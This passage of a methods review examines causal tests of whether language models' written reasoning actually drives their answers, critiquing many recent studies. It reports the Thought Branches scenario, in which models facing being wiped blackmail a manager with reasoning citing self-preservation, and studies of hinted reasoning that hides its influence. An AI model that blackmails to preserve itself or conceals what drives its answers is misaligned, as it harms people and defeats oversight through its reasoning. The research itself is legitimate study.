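In mathematics, ChatGPT's answers depended almost entirely on the reasoning, whereas GPT-4's depended more on the question. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30 per cent of the time when given reasoning for a changed question. Paul and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably use their reasoning. But it is sensible for a model to ignore reasoning written for a different question. A small indirect effect could mean that the model detected the mismatch, and it might still rely on reasoning that fits the question.

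### Edits with a known consequence

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer. In RiceChem, for example, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false and adding up their weights. If the researchers flip an item worth two points, the score should change by exactly two. In three other tasks, the intermediate result is a checklist for a factual claim (AVeriTeC), a query for a table (TabFact) or a step-by-step record of a program's variables (CRUXEval).

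They introduced an error into the model's intermediate result when it was right and corrected it when it was wrong, then asked for the answer again. The table shows how often the answer matched the intermediate result, averaged over twelve open models.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
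| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Somov and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by the gap between the first and last columns. This gap cannot be negative, and it can be large even when the edits do no overall harm. On RiceChem, Qwen-3 8B was consistent in 63 per cent of cases before the edits and 71 per cent after them, but its gap was still 11 points. Some cases became inconsistent, while more became consistent. A model that makes random errors when adding numbers would produce the same pattern.

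Slips are a less convincing explanation for CRUXEval. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, was consistent in 74 per cent of cases before the edits but only 17 per cent after them, while the smallest Qwen model stayed at 26 per cent. A capable model can work out the program's output from the code in the question, so it does not need the edited record.

Somov and colleagues then gave the models a tool that applied the rule, so the models only had to pass on the intermediate result. The gap usually fell below three points. They interpret this as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty applying the rule. For CRUXEval, however, they interpret the same improvement as evidence that the models had been bypassing the record. The tool prevents both problems, so the improvement does not show which one occurred.

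Instructing Qwen-3 8B to trust the edited result over the question raised the share of cases in which it was consistent both times from 52 to 63 per cent on RiceChem, but lowered it from 31 to 21 per cent on AVeriTeC. Fine-tuning the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the RiceChem share to 73 per cent. On AVeriTeC, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 63 to 92 per cent but left consistency almost unchanged, at 29 per cent.

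### Training a model to rely on its reasoning

CASE, the method of Wang and colleagues, tries to remove the direct arrow from question to answer. In their definition, reasoning is faithful if the question adds nothing once the reasoning is known:

P(y | q, r) = P(y | r)

They fine-tune a model on four kinds of examples:

- ordinary questions with correct reasoning and answers;
- the same questions with reasoning that leads to a different answer, followed by that answer;
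- questions with a misleading hint, followed by the original reasoning and answer;
- reasoning and answers without any question.

The model learns only how to answer from the last three kinds of training example, so it does not learn to write the misleading reasoning. When the trained model answers, a mask stops it from directly using the words of the question.

Across three models and four benchmarks, CASE improved overall faithfulness by an average of 37 per cent relative to the strongest alternative, with competitive accuracy. The faithfulness measures included truncating the reasoning, replacing it with dots, and estimating direct and indirect effects. Part of the improvement may occur because the training examples with altered reasoning closely resemble the test for indirect effects.

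The mask also lets information about the question reach the answer indirectly. The model still has access to the question while it writes its reasoning, and the answer can draw on the internal states it produces for each word. These states may contain information that the text never mentions, perhaps even an answer the model has already computed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that information about the question remains in these states, but they count it as part of the reasoning. Deleting the question before the model answers would remove this information, but when they tried it, both accuracy and faithfulness were lower than with the mask.

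### Planted errors and deleted steps

If a model relies on its written reasoning, a mistake in that reasoning should affect its answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could follow the mistake to a wrong answer, correct it openly, or ignore it and continue as if the step had been right. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B as percentages.

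| Task | Original accuracy | Ignored the mistake | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

Gemma followed mistakes more often on tasks where it was less accurate. The kind of mistake cannot explain the whole pattern, because Gemma followed wrong numbers in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K and 64.5 per cent on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation they could explain to difficulty. The kind of mistake still seems to matter within a task, because Gemma followed mistakes expressed in words at most 24.2 per cent of the time on the same arithmetic.

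The distinction between ignoring a mistake and correcting it is unreliable. A language model classified the continuations, and changing its instructions moved the share labelled "ignored" from 4 to 89 per cent of those that did not follow the mistake. Two human annotators agreed in every case on whether the continuation followed the mistake.

Jia and Mu argue that if the model still reaches the right answer despite a mistake in its written reasoning, that reasoning did not determine the answer. This is too strong when the model corrects the mistake, since the correction is also written reasoning and the answer may depend on it. Cases where the model ignores the mistake are better evidence, although they show only that the answer did not depend on that step. Jia and Mu include only questions that the model first answered correctly, which *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought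 Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats as a form of selection.

Models also ignore their own mistakes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes solutions to math problems in which a written step was wrong but the final answer was right. The models must have done some of the work for those answers outside the text.

Deleting a step from the reasoning doesn't introduce a contradiction, but the step may be redundant. If someone deletes the arrival time of 14:35 from the reasoning about the train, the model can still work it out by adding 25 minutes to 14:10.

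Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. They replaced one reasoning step at a time with a marker and asked for the answer again. Only about 10 per cent of the replacements changed the answer. They counted any change as an effect of the replacement, so even this figure may include changes caused by random variation between runs.

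They add that deletions improved predictions more often than they harmed them. But ChatGPT's published accuracy fell by two points after deletions, so more answers must have gone from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The claim compares the rate of improvement among the eight questions that ChatGPT first got wrong with the rate of harm among the 92 it got right. If all questions had the same number of steps, the figures imply that an average deletion repaired about a third of the eight wrong answers (roughly three) and spoiled 5 per cent of the 92 right ones (roughly five).

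It is also unclear what Afolabi and colleagues deleted, because they write that they removed each step "from the original question". If they removed facts from the question, they measured the effect of those facts, as Matton and colleagues did, and the small effects are little evidence about the written reasoning.

### Changing the model's internal states

An edit to the written reasoning becomes part of the model's input, so the inconsistency it introduces may itself affect the output. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with edits to the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Their questions require the model to look up two to six invented facts in a row and state each intermediate result. In the text edits, they replaced one stated result with another and let the model continue. In the internal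 edits, they left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at the words stating the result with activations from a run in which that step had a different result. They counted an edit as successful only if the model switched to the particular answer implied by the new result.

For Qwen3-4B, 88.2 per cent of text edits succeeded, compared with 76.9 per cent of internal edits. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much the answer depends on the reasoning. But the internal method misses some real dependence, which may explain part of the difference. When they made the same internal change to the fact in the question, only 83 per cent of answers switched, although the correct answer depends on that fact.

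With a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate of internal edits fell from 68.4 per cent for two facts to 29.7 per cent for six. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the reasoning becomes mere narration on harder problems. A weak model may also miss the predicted answer because it makes mistakes in the remaining steps, and longer problems give it more chances to make them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare a model's internal states when it answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features, each of which ideally represents one concept. They find the features that are active in both runs at the point where the model answers, subtract them from the direct run and record the fall in the answer's probability:

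Δp = P(answer | activations) − P(answer | activations without the shared features)

In five models, removing the shared features lowered the probability almost as much as removing the same number of the most active features. Removing other features at random had almost no effect. The amount of overlap between the two runs did not predict Δp well. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

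Wang and colleagues interpret a large Δp as evidence of faithful reasoning. But the main experiment changes a run in which the model wrote no reasoning, and it includes only questions where both runs gave the same answer. Suppose a model worked out the answer immediately and then wrote reasoning that had no effect. The features that represent the answer would be active in both runs, and removing them would give a large Δp. The measure can therefore show that the two answers have a common internal basis, but not that the written reasoning contributed to either.

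### Letting the model write the alternative

Resampling avoids unnatural text by having the model write the replacement itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the importance of a sentence in four steps:

1. Keep the reasoning up to the sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times, writing a new sentence each time.
2. Discard the continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
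3. Keep the original sentence and have the model continue 100 times after it.
4. Compare the final answers from the two sets, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

This is a randomised experiment. Once the question, the model and the earlier text are fixed, only chance determines the next sentence. Nothing can confound the relationship between that sentence and the answer, so no adjustment is necessary.

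Letting the model finish also avoids a flaw in tests that force an early answer. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero is dropped. If the model would reliably correct this mistake later, its earlier sentences may already have made 19 the likely final answer, but forcing it to answer before the correction would probably still give 20.

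Bogdan and colleagues applied both methods to 20 solutions of ten hard math problems. With forced answers, calculations seemed to matter most, but with resampling, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more. Calculations may matter less because the plan has already determined them.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that steps with a clear effect were relatively rare, especially on easy problems. A step's wording often didn't show whether it had an effect. In one geometry solution, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer, but a later step, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", raised that chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

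Du and colleagues also found that 61 per cent of a small model's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards when its reasoning mode was on, compared with 24 per cent when it was off. They conclude that the model has effectively solved these problems before the response begins. But every continuation includes the rest of the reasoning, so a high probability at the start shows only that the model will probably reason its way to the right answer. It might do much worse if it had to answer immediately.

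Resampling has its own overlap problem. If the model writes the same calculation every time, step 2 leaves few continuations or none, and those that remain may be unusual. The method also takes a lot of computation. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so analysing one solution takes about 14,400 continuations. Researchers who can't control the model's reasoning, as with many closed models, have to rely on recorded cases and adjustment instead.

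### Ideas that come back

A model may drop an idea from one sentence and repeat it in the next. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples again each time the idea returns, and counts how many attempts it takes to keep it out. The paper uses a test scenario where an AI system learns from company emails that a manager plans to wipe the system and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him, and their reasoning often mentions self-preservation.

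Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Removing statements that planned the blackmail had a larger effect, which is less surprising because removing every mention of the plan comes close to removing the decision. Macar and colleagues caution that their results do not settle whether self-preservation plays a part in the models' internal processing.

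They also tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other models had average effects close to zero. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point in the reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely. Off-distribution text made the effects look too small here, because the model often ignored or quickly overwrote sentences that did not fit. In their study of classifiers, Hase and colleagues had thought that such text inflated the measured effects.

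### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Macar and colleagues used resampling to study hints that affect a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and picked 40 questions where the hint made a wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of that reasoning and had the model continue from there 100 times.

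This combination of an unhinted question and hinted reasoning corresponds to the middle row of the train example, so it measures an indirect effect. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, was 30 per cent less common in reasoning written with a hint. Such reasoning, which Macar and colleagues describe as "nudged", influences the answer without showing where the influence came from.

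The size of the increase is harder to interpret because all 40 pieces of reasoning ended in the hinted answer, and almost any argument for an answer will make the model more likely to give it. The right comparison would be reasoning that ended in the same wrong answer but was written without a hint.

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in the name. They estimated that the sentences in the model's reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the difference between its decisions about Black women and White men. They got this estimate from a regression on reasoning the model had written, without resampling. If the regression omits a sentence that affects both the later reasoning and the decision, it can attribute the effect to the wrong sentences.

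## Frontdoor and instrumental-variable estimates for written reasoning

Editing and resampling both require control over what a model writes before it answers. Users of many closed models don't have this control, and often can't see the output probabilities either. Backdoor adjustment can't be used instead, because nobody can measure all the biases a model has learned from its training text. Several research groups have therefore tried frontdoor adjustment, with the written reasoning as the mediator, much as the work on graph networks used completed graphs. Their methods improve accuracy, but there is little reason to think they estimate an effect correctly.

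### Causal Prompting

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Prompting*, start from this causal graph:

prompt → reasoning → answer

prompt ← learned bias → answer

The prompt consists of the test question and a few solved examples. If the graph is right, the frontdoor formula gives

P(a | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) Σ_x′ P(a | r, x′) P(x′)

where x is the prompt, r the reasoning, a the answer, and x′ runs over all prompts. The inner sum is P(a | do(r)), the probability of the answer if someone set the reasoning to r. Zhang and colleagues estimate both halves by sampling:

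1. Have the model write 40 pieces of reasoning for the prompt.
2. Turn each piece into a vector with a smaller language model, and group the vectors into eight clusters.
3. Keep the piece closest to the centre of each cluster. The cluster's share of the 40 pieces is the estimate of P(r | x).
4. For each piece kept, find solved examples whose wrong reasoning resembles it. Put these examples, with both wrong and correct reasoning, before the test question, and have the model improve the piece and answer, ten times. The share of these answers that equal a is the estimate of P(a | do(r)).
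5. Multiply the two estimates for each cluster, add up the products, and choose the answer with the highest total.

In one example from Causal Prompting, a merchant can buy $5,000 of jewellery that will gain 2.5 per cent or $8,000 of gadgets that will gain 1.2 per cent. The largest possible profit is $125, from the jewellery. Of the 40 pieces of reasoning, 19 ended in $96 and 18 in $125, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Causal Prompting gives $125 a total of 0.755 and $96 a total of 0.1725.

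The clustering caused this reversal. Six of the eight pieces kept in step 3 ended in $125, and their clusters made up 82.5 per cent of the sample. The other two clusters contained only seven pieces, so at least 12 of the 19 pieces that ended in $96 were in clusters represented by a piece ending in $125. The weights therefore do not match what the model wrote. The new answers in step 4 slightly reduced the share for $125, from 0.825 to 0.755.

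### Better answers

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on seven datasets, and Causal Prompting beat three simpler prompting methods on all of them. The table shows Llama 3's percentage of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of questions that require several facts. In the last column, step 4 used randomly chosen examples.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Causal Prompting | With random examples |
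|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4 | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| MATH (algebra) | 56.6 | 62.8 | 53.0 |
| HotpotQA | 52.7 | 58.5 | 56.9 |
| MuSiQue | 41.4 | 48.1 | 47.4 |

Similar examples give better answers than random ones, and Zhang and colleagues interpret the lower scores in the last column as evidence that similar examples also estimate P(a | do(r)) more accurately. But the formula averages over all prompts according to how common they are, and random examples come closer to that average than the most similar ones do.

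The best evidence that Causal Prompting reduces bias comes from deliberately misleading inputs. One task asks for the sentiment towards a particular feature of a product, and the altered texts may praise other features while criticising that one. On these texts, Llama 2's accuracy was 64.7 per cent with Causal Prompting and 42.6 per cent with a majority vote. On the original texts, its accuracy was slightly lower with Causal Prompting (73.0 per cent) than with a majority vote (75.2 per cent).

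The main results somewhat overstate the procedure's benefit because it runs only when the majority answer's share of the votes falls below a threshold, and the published scores use the best threshold for each model and dataset. Accuracy dropped sharply when Llama 3 used the procedure on every question in the language-understanding tasks. Zhang and colleagues explain that the wrong and correct reasoning in the examples usually lead to opposite labels, which can make the model abandon a correct answer.

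### The effect of a prompt

Even perfect accuracy would not validate the estimate, because the effect of a prompt on a model's answer includes the model's mistakes. P(a | do(x)) is the probability that the model answers a when someone enters x. A researcher can estimate it by entering x repeatedly and counting the answers. Entering the merchant's question 40 times gives 0.45 for $125. Causal Prompting's 0.755 is a worse estimate of this effect, although it is a better guide to the right answer. The learned bias is part of the mechanism that turns the question into an answer, and it cannot confound the experiment because it does not influence which question the researcher enters.

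Keeping the question fixed also removes most of the adjustment. Zhang and colleagues vary only the solved examples, because rewriting the question would change its meaning. If the whole prompt stayed fixed, the formula would become

Σ_r P(r | x) P(a | r, x) = P(a | x)

which is the raw probability that the adjustment should correct. A real average over prompts would have to pair the reasoning about jewellery with questions about unrelated subjects. The model would almost never write that reasoning for those questions, so overlap would fail.

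### Checking the frontdoor conditions

The condition that language models most clearly violate is that the mediator carries the whole effect; the experiments with swapped questions found direct effects. Wang and colleagues, who developed CASE to block the direct route, explain why developers don't simply train models to answer from the reasoning alone: many different pieces of reasoning can be valid for one question, and such training might produce poor reasoning that merely reveals the answer. Causal Prompting leaves the direct route open because the prompt in step 4 contains the test question.

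Another difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues describe the hidden variable as a latent concept or implicit reasoning that the model follows instead of its written reasoning. If the question triggers this implicit reasoning, which then affects the answer, the implicit reasoning is a second mediator. Part of the question's effect then reaches the answer without passing through the text, which again breaks the first condition.

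The second condition, that nothing confounds question and reasoning, holds when a researcher chooses the questions. The third requires the question to block every backdoor path from reasoning to answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that learned bias may also affect the reasoning, which would open such a path, but they omit the arrow from bias to reasoning to keep the graph simple. They defend this by observing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong in the last step. In the merchant example, however, the mistaken last step is part of the written reasoning, which compares the final values of the goods instead of the profits.

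As with graph networks, this confounding arises only in data from more than one model. Suppose a closed service uses two models equally often for the same question, and the logs don't record which one answered. The stronger model writes good reasoning 90 per cent of the time and answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, whatever it wrote. For the weaker model, both figures are 10 per cent. The reasoning has no effect in either model, yet a correct answer follows good reasoning with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and bad reasoning with probability 0.18. The difference is a false effect of 0.64. An analyst would need an adjustment to remove it, but adjusting for the question would leave it unchanged because every case has the same question.

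### Questions that come with documents

The conditional version of frontdoor adjustment allows for a measured confounder of question and reasoning. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, use it for questions that come with documents, which may influence both the question and the reasoning. If q is the question and e the documents, the formula is

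P(a | do(q)) = Σ_e P(e) Σ_r P(r | q, e) Σ_q′ P(a | r, q′, e) P(q′ | e)

The reasoning must still carry the whole effect of the question. Zhao and colleagues then drop the sum over q′ because the question is fixed, which leaves

Σ_e P(e) Σ_r P(r | q, e) P(a | r, q, e) = Σ_e P(a | q, e) P(e)

This is backdoor adjustment for the documents. It does nothing about the hidden bias that was the reason for using a frontdoor method.

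To vary the documents, Zhao and colleagues have the model pick the five names or other entities most relevant to the question, and replace four of them at a time. The model then writes new reasoning from each altered version. They estimate P(r | q, e) as the share of this new reasoning that resembles the original, and P(a | r, q, e) as the share of the reasoning resembling the original that leads to a different answer.

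In one example, the documents mention an actress called Kerry Marie Butler, and the question asks for her middle name. Suppose an altered version calls her Kerry Jane Butler. The score for "Marie" goes up if the model reasons in much the same way but answers "Jane", and goes down if it still answers "Marie". The score sensibly favours answers that the model reads in the documents over answers it remembers. But it is backwards as an estimate of a probability, since a model that always answered "Marie" would give "Marie" an estimated probability of zero.

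The method nevertheless chose better answers. With it, Llama 3 got an average of 40.6 per cent of questions exactly right across four datasets, compared with 37.9 per cent with Causal Prompting and 36.3 per cent with a majority vote. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 48.4, 46.3 and 45.3 per cent. None of these experiments had a known effect to check the estimates against.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) concede in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* that the frontdoor assumptions may not hold consistently across tasks. Their system uses a classifier to choose a formula for each question. It chooses the standard formula for arithmetic and the conditional one for questions that combine several pieces of information. For common-sense questions and fact-checking, the choice depends on whether documents are available. But the classifier only recognises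 types of question, so it cannot detect a direct route to the answer or a hidden confounder, and both formulas assume full mediation.

Li and colleagues also replace full reasoning with short sketches, and report higher accuracy at lower cost than existing prompting methods. The sketches probably make full mediation less plausible, because the model has to do any omitted steps outside the text.

### Instrumental variables

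An instrumental variable, or instrument, is another way to deal with a hidden confounder. It must meet three conditions:

- It changes the treatment.
- It affects the outcome only through the treatment.
- It has no common cause with the outcome.

Suppose a clinic sends gym vouchers to randomly chosen patients. Of the patients with a voucher, 50 per cent exercise, compared with 20 per cent of the others, and the voucher group's average blood pressure is 1.5 points lower. If exercise has the same effect on everyone, that effect is −1.5 / 0.3 = −5 points. Motivated patients may both exercise more and eat better, but random assignment makes them about equally common in both groups.

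Suppose the envelope also contained advice about salt, which lowered the average by 0.9 points. Then only 0.6 points of the drop came from exercise, so its real effect is −2. The records of vouchers, exercise and blood pressure would be the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether the second condition holds.

This condition is hard to meet for written reasoning because the model can normally still see anything added to the prompt when it writes its answer. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier method, DeCoT, that uses external knowledge as an instrument to estimate the effect of reasoning on the answer. But if that knowledge is in the prompt, the model may take the answer directly from it.

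### Planted errors in FACT-E

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, use planted errors as an instrument. They want to measure whether the later steps of a piece of reasoning follow from the earlier ones. Simply asking a language model is unreliable, because models tend to approve of their own writing. FACT-E scores a piece of reasoning as follows:

1. Split the reasoning after one of its steps.
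2. Have the model write another continuation from the same beginning, with a planted error such as a wrong operation or a contradiction.
3. Have the model judge the two continuations, and record 1 if it prefers the original and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Repeat this for other steps and other kinds of error, and average the results.
5. Multiply the average by a second score, which measures how confidently the judge accepts that the reasoning leads to the correct answer.

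FACT-E scores several candidate pieces of reasoning for a question and selects the one with the highest score. With GPT-3.5, the selected reasoning gave the right answer to 54.09 per cent of problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. Ordinary written reasoning reached 52.18 per cent and a majority vote 51.09 per cent. The weakest of the five baselines were Polish, which rewrites the problem and reached 41.00 per cent, and Denoise, which hides parts of the text for the model to restore and reached 42.62 per cent. Sun and colleagues used 500 questions per task, so FACT-E's lead of less than two points over ordinary written reasoning could easily be luck.

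Across four models and three datasets, the standard version of FACT-E ranked first or second in eight of 12 comparisons and last in one, on school mathematics with GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning it selected was more clearly useful as examples in a prompt. Five such examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions from 49.6 to 63.4 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent for the best alternative.

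The claim about the instrument conflicts with the paper's own causal graph, which contains these arrows:

error → reasoning → judge's evaluation → score

error → judge's evaluation

A valid instrument must affect the outcome only through the treatment. If the reasoning is the treatment and the score is the outcome, the judge's bias fails this condition. Sun and colleagues state that the bias influences both the reasoning and the evaluation, so it also affects the score by a path that doesn't go through the reasoning.

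They could remove that arrow by arguing that the judge reacts to an error only because it is in the text. But FACT-E would still not produce an instrumental-variable estimate, because it never relates the change in the outcome to the change in the treatment. Its formula for the effect is

E(Y | X, M, do(no error)) − E(Y | X, M, do(error))

where X is the reasoning, M the evaluation and Y the score. In the graph, the error can affect the score only through X and M, so comparing cases with equal X and M removes its whole effect. Any remaining difference would come from the judge's bias, because the evaluation is a collider of error and bias.

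The procedure does not follow this formula, since it only counts the judge's preferences. Sun and colleagues argue that the judge's bias toward its own style should cancel out, because the same model writes both continuations from the same beginning. That is a good reason to compare two texts instead of rating one. But a judge that chose at random would pick the original half the time, so the average would be 0.5 when the effect should be zero.

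A preference also doesn't show that one step depends on another. In one example, the original continuation correctly calculates the side of a triangle as √51, and the one with the planted error gets 10. The judge could prefer the original simply because its answer is right. Unlike Jia and Mu's test with planted mistakes, FACT-E's score does not measure whether the error changed the answer.

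## Which cases are counted

An experiment on written reasoning gives one result per question, and researchers report the average. Even if every result is correct, the average can mislead when the questions they count differ from those they leave out. This can happen when they select questions by a collider, a variable that two other variables affect.

Suppose half of a town's new restaurants have good food and half have a good location, and the two are unrelated. A restaurant survives its first year if it has at least one of them. Out of 100 restaurants, 25 have both, 25 have only good food, 25 have only a good location, and 25 have neither and close. A critic who visits the 75 survivors finds good food in 50 of them, or 67 per cent, although only half of the original 100 had it. The critic also finds good food in every survivor with a bad location but in only half of those with a good one,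 and may wrongly conclude that a bad location leads to better food. Survival is a collider, meaning that food and location both affect it, so visiting only survivors makes the two appear related.

### Counting only correct answers

Some researchers count only questions that the model first answered correctly, as Jia and Mu did when they planted mistakes in its reasoning. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, a preprint from October 2026, Yueer Pan and Yuexi Pan calculate how this rule changes the average.

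Let C = 1 if the model answers the original question correctly, and A = 1 if it responds appropriately to the intervention, for example by giving the answer that follows from an edited step. The response rate among correct answers is E(AC)/P(C = 1), because AC is 1 only when both are. The rate among all answers is E(A). The gap between them is

Δ = E(AC)/P(C = 1) − E(A)

= [E(AC) − E(A) P(C = 1)] / P(C = 1)

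= Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance is positive if appropriate responses and correct answers tend to occur together. The formula is pure algebra and needs no causal assumptions.

Suppose the model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and responds appropriately in 70 per cent of those cases and 30 per cent of the others. The rate is 0.70 if only correctly answered questions are counted, and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 if all are counted, a gap of 0.08. The covariance formula gives the same result, (0.56 − 0.62 × 0.8)/0.8 = 0.08. The gap also equals the share of wrong answers times the difference between the two response rates, 0.2 × 0.4, so it shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

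Because the gap depends on accuracy, the rule can reverse a comparison between models. For example, a model with 90 per cent accuracy might respond appropriately in 65 per cent of the cases it gets right and 55 per cent of the rest, or 64 per cent overall. A model with 50 per cent accuracy might respond appropriately in 70 per cent of the cases it gets right and 30 per cent of the rest, or 50 per cent overall. The less accurate model then scores higher when only correct answers are counted, although it scores lower overall.

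Pan and Pan describe two ways A and C can become related. One is through task difficulty. When a problem is long, the model is more likely to get the original answer wrong and to mishandle the edit. Counting only correct answers then leaves mostly easy problems, which have higher response rates.

The other route involves shortcuts. A model can reach the right answer through its written reasoning or through a shortcut, such as copying an answer that appears in the prompt. Correctness is then a collider of reasoning and shortcut. If the model uses each in half of all cases, independently, and either is enough to produce the right answer, then, as in the restaurant example, the model relies on its reasoning in 50 per cent of all cases but 67 per cent of the correct ones.

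That figure rises because relying on the reasoning helps the model to be right, not because of the shortcuts. Without shortcuts, every correct answer would come from the reasoning, and the selected rate would be 100 per cent. Pan and Pan prove that in this simple case the gap shrinks as shortcuts become more common. The collider adds a false link between reasoning and shortcuts, like the one between bad locations and good cooking.

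### Four models on arithmetic problems

Pan and Pan measured the gap with arithmetic problems whose steps build on earlier results. They gave each model the original problem and, separately, a version that set one intermediate value to a new number. A program calculated the right answer to both, so they could score the response to the altered version even when the model had got the original wrong.

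| Model | Problems | Accuracy (%) | Response rate, all (%) | Response rate, correct only (%) | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0 | 44.0 | 45.6 | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 58.6 | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

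All four gaps are positive, but two of the intervals include zero. With the models pooled, the odds of an appropriate response were 1.7 times as high after a correct answer as after a wrong one. The association remained significant without GLM-5.3, which supplied most of the data.

As a stand-in for difficulty, Pan and Pan counted the operations in each problem that an edit could change. If D is that count, the covariance splits into two parts:

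Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(A, C | D)]

The first part of the gap comes from differences between problems with different counts, and the second from differences among problems with the same count. For GLM-5.3, the first part accounts for 42.8 per cent of the gap, or 3.1 of the 7.4 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accounts for 21.9 per cent, with a wide interval that includes zero.

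These shares describe an association and don't prove that difficulty caused that much of the gap. The number of operations is also only a rough measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell from 75 per cent with one operation to 30 per cent with 11, but its response rate was 92 per cent with one operation, 32 per cent with seven and 55 per cent with 11. When Pan and Pan grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the right answer, the share was 26.6 per cent.

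The main experiments did not test the shortcut route. The prompts contained a hint, a possible answer that the model could copy, and a detector found no copying. But it could not detect a model that used a correct hint without saying so, and 72 per cent of the hints were correct. In separate small probes, Pan and Pan told models to rely on a stated value that was wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave that value as its answer in all 12 usable cases, and GLM-5.2 did so in none of five. In one case, the model worked out the right value in its reasoning and then gave the stated one. Counting only correct answers would exclude this case, although the answer clearly contradicts the reasoning.

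A more basic limit is that the edit changes the problem, not reasoning the model has already written, so A records whether the model solves a second, similar problem. Arithmetic skill alone would make A and C correlate. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.8-Max solved all 20 of its original problems but only 12 of the edited ones. Still, the size of these gaps is weak evidence about experiments that edit written reasoning. Pan and Pan also have no results from other tasks at intermediate accuracy, and they have not published the models' raw outputs.

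Jia and Mu found that Gemma followed planted mistakes more often in hard reasoning (40.9 per cent) than in school mathematics (3.9 per cent). These rates cover only the questions that Gemma first got right. Depending on how Gemma would have responded on the other questions, the overall rate could be from 24 to 66 per cent in hard reasoning and from 3 to 17 per cent in mathematics. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the tasks holds despite the selection rule, although the overall rates are uncertain.

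### Answers that stay the same without reasoning

In a test that takes less compute, the researcher asks the model each question twice, once with written reasoning and once without. If the answer stays the same, the researcher concludes that the model didn't need the reasoning. Lanham's group used this test to compare models of different sizes. The score covers every question in a dataset, so no cases are selected, but the model's accuracy can confound it. A model that knows a subject gives the right answer both times. If it is 95 per cent accurate both with and without reasoning, its two answers must match on at least 90 per cent of the questions, whatever role the reasoning plays.

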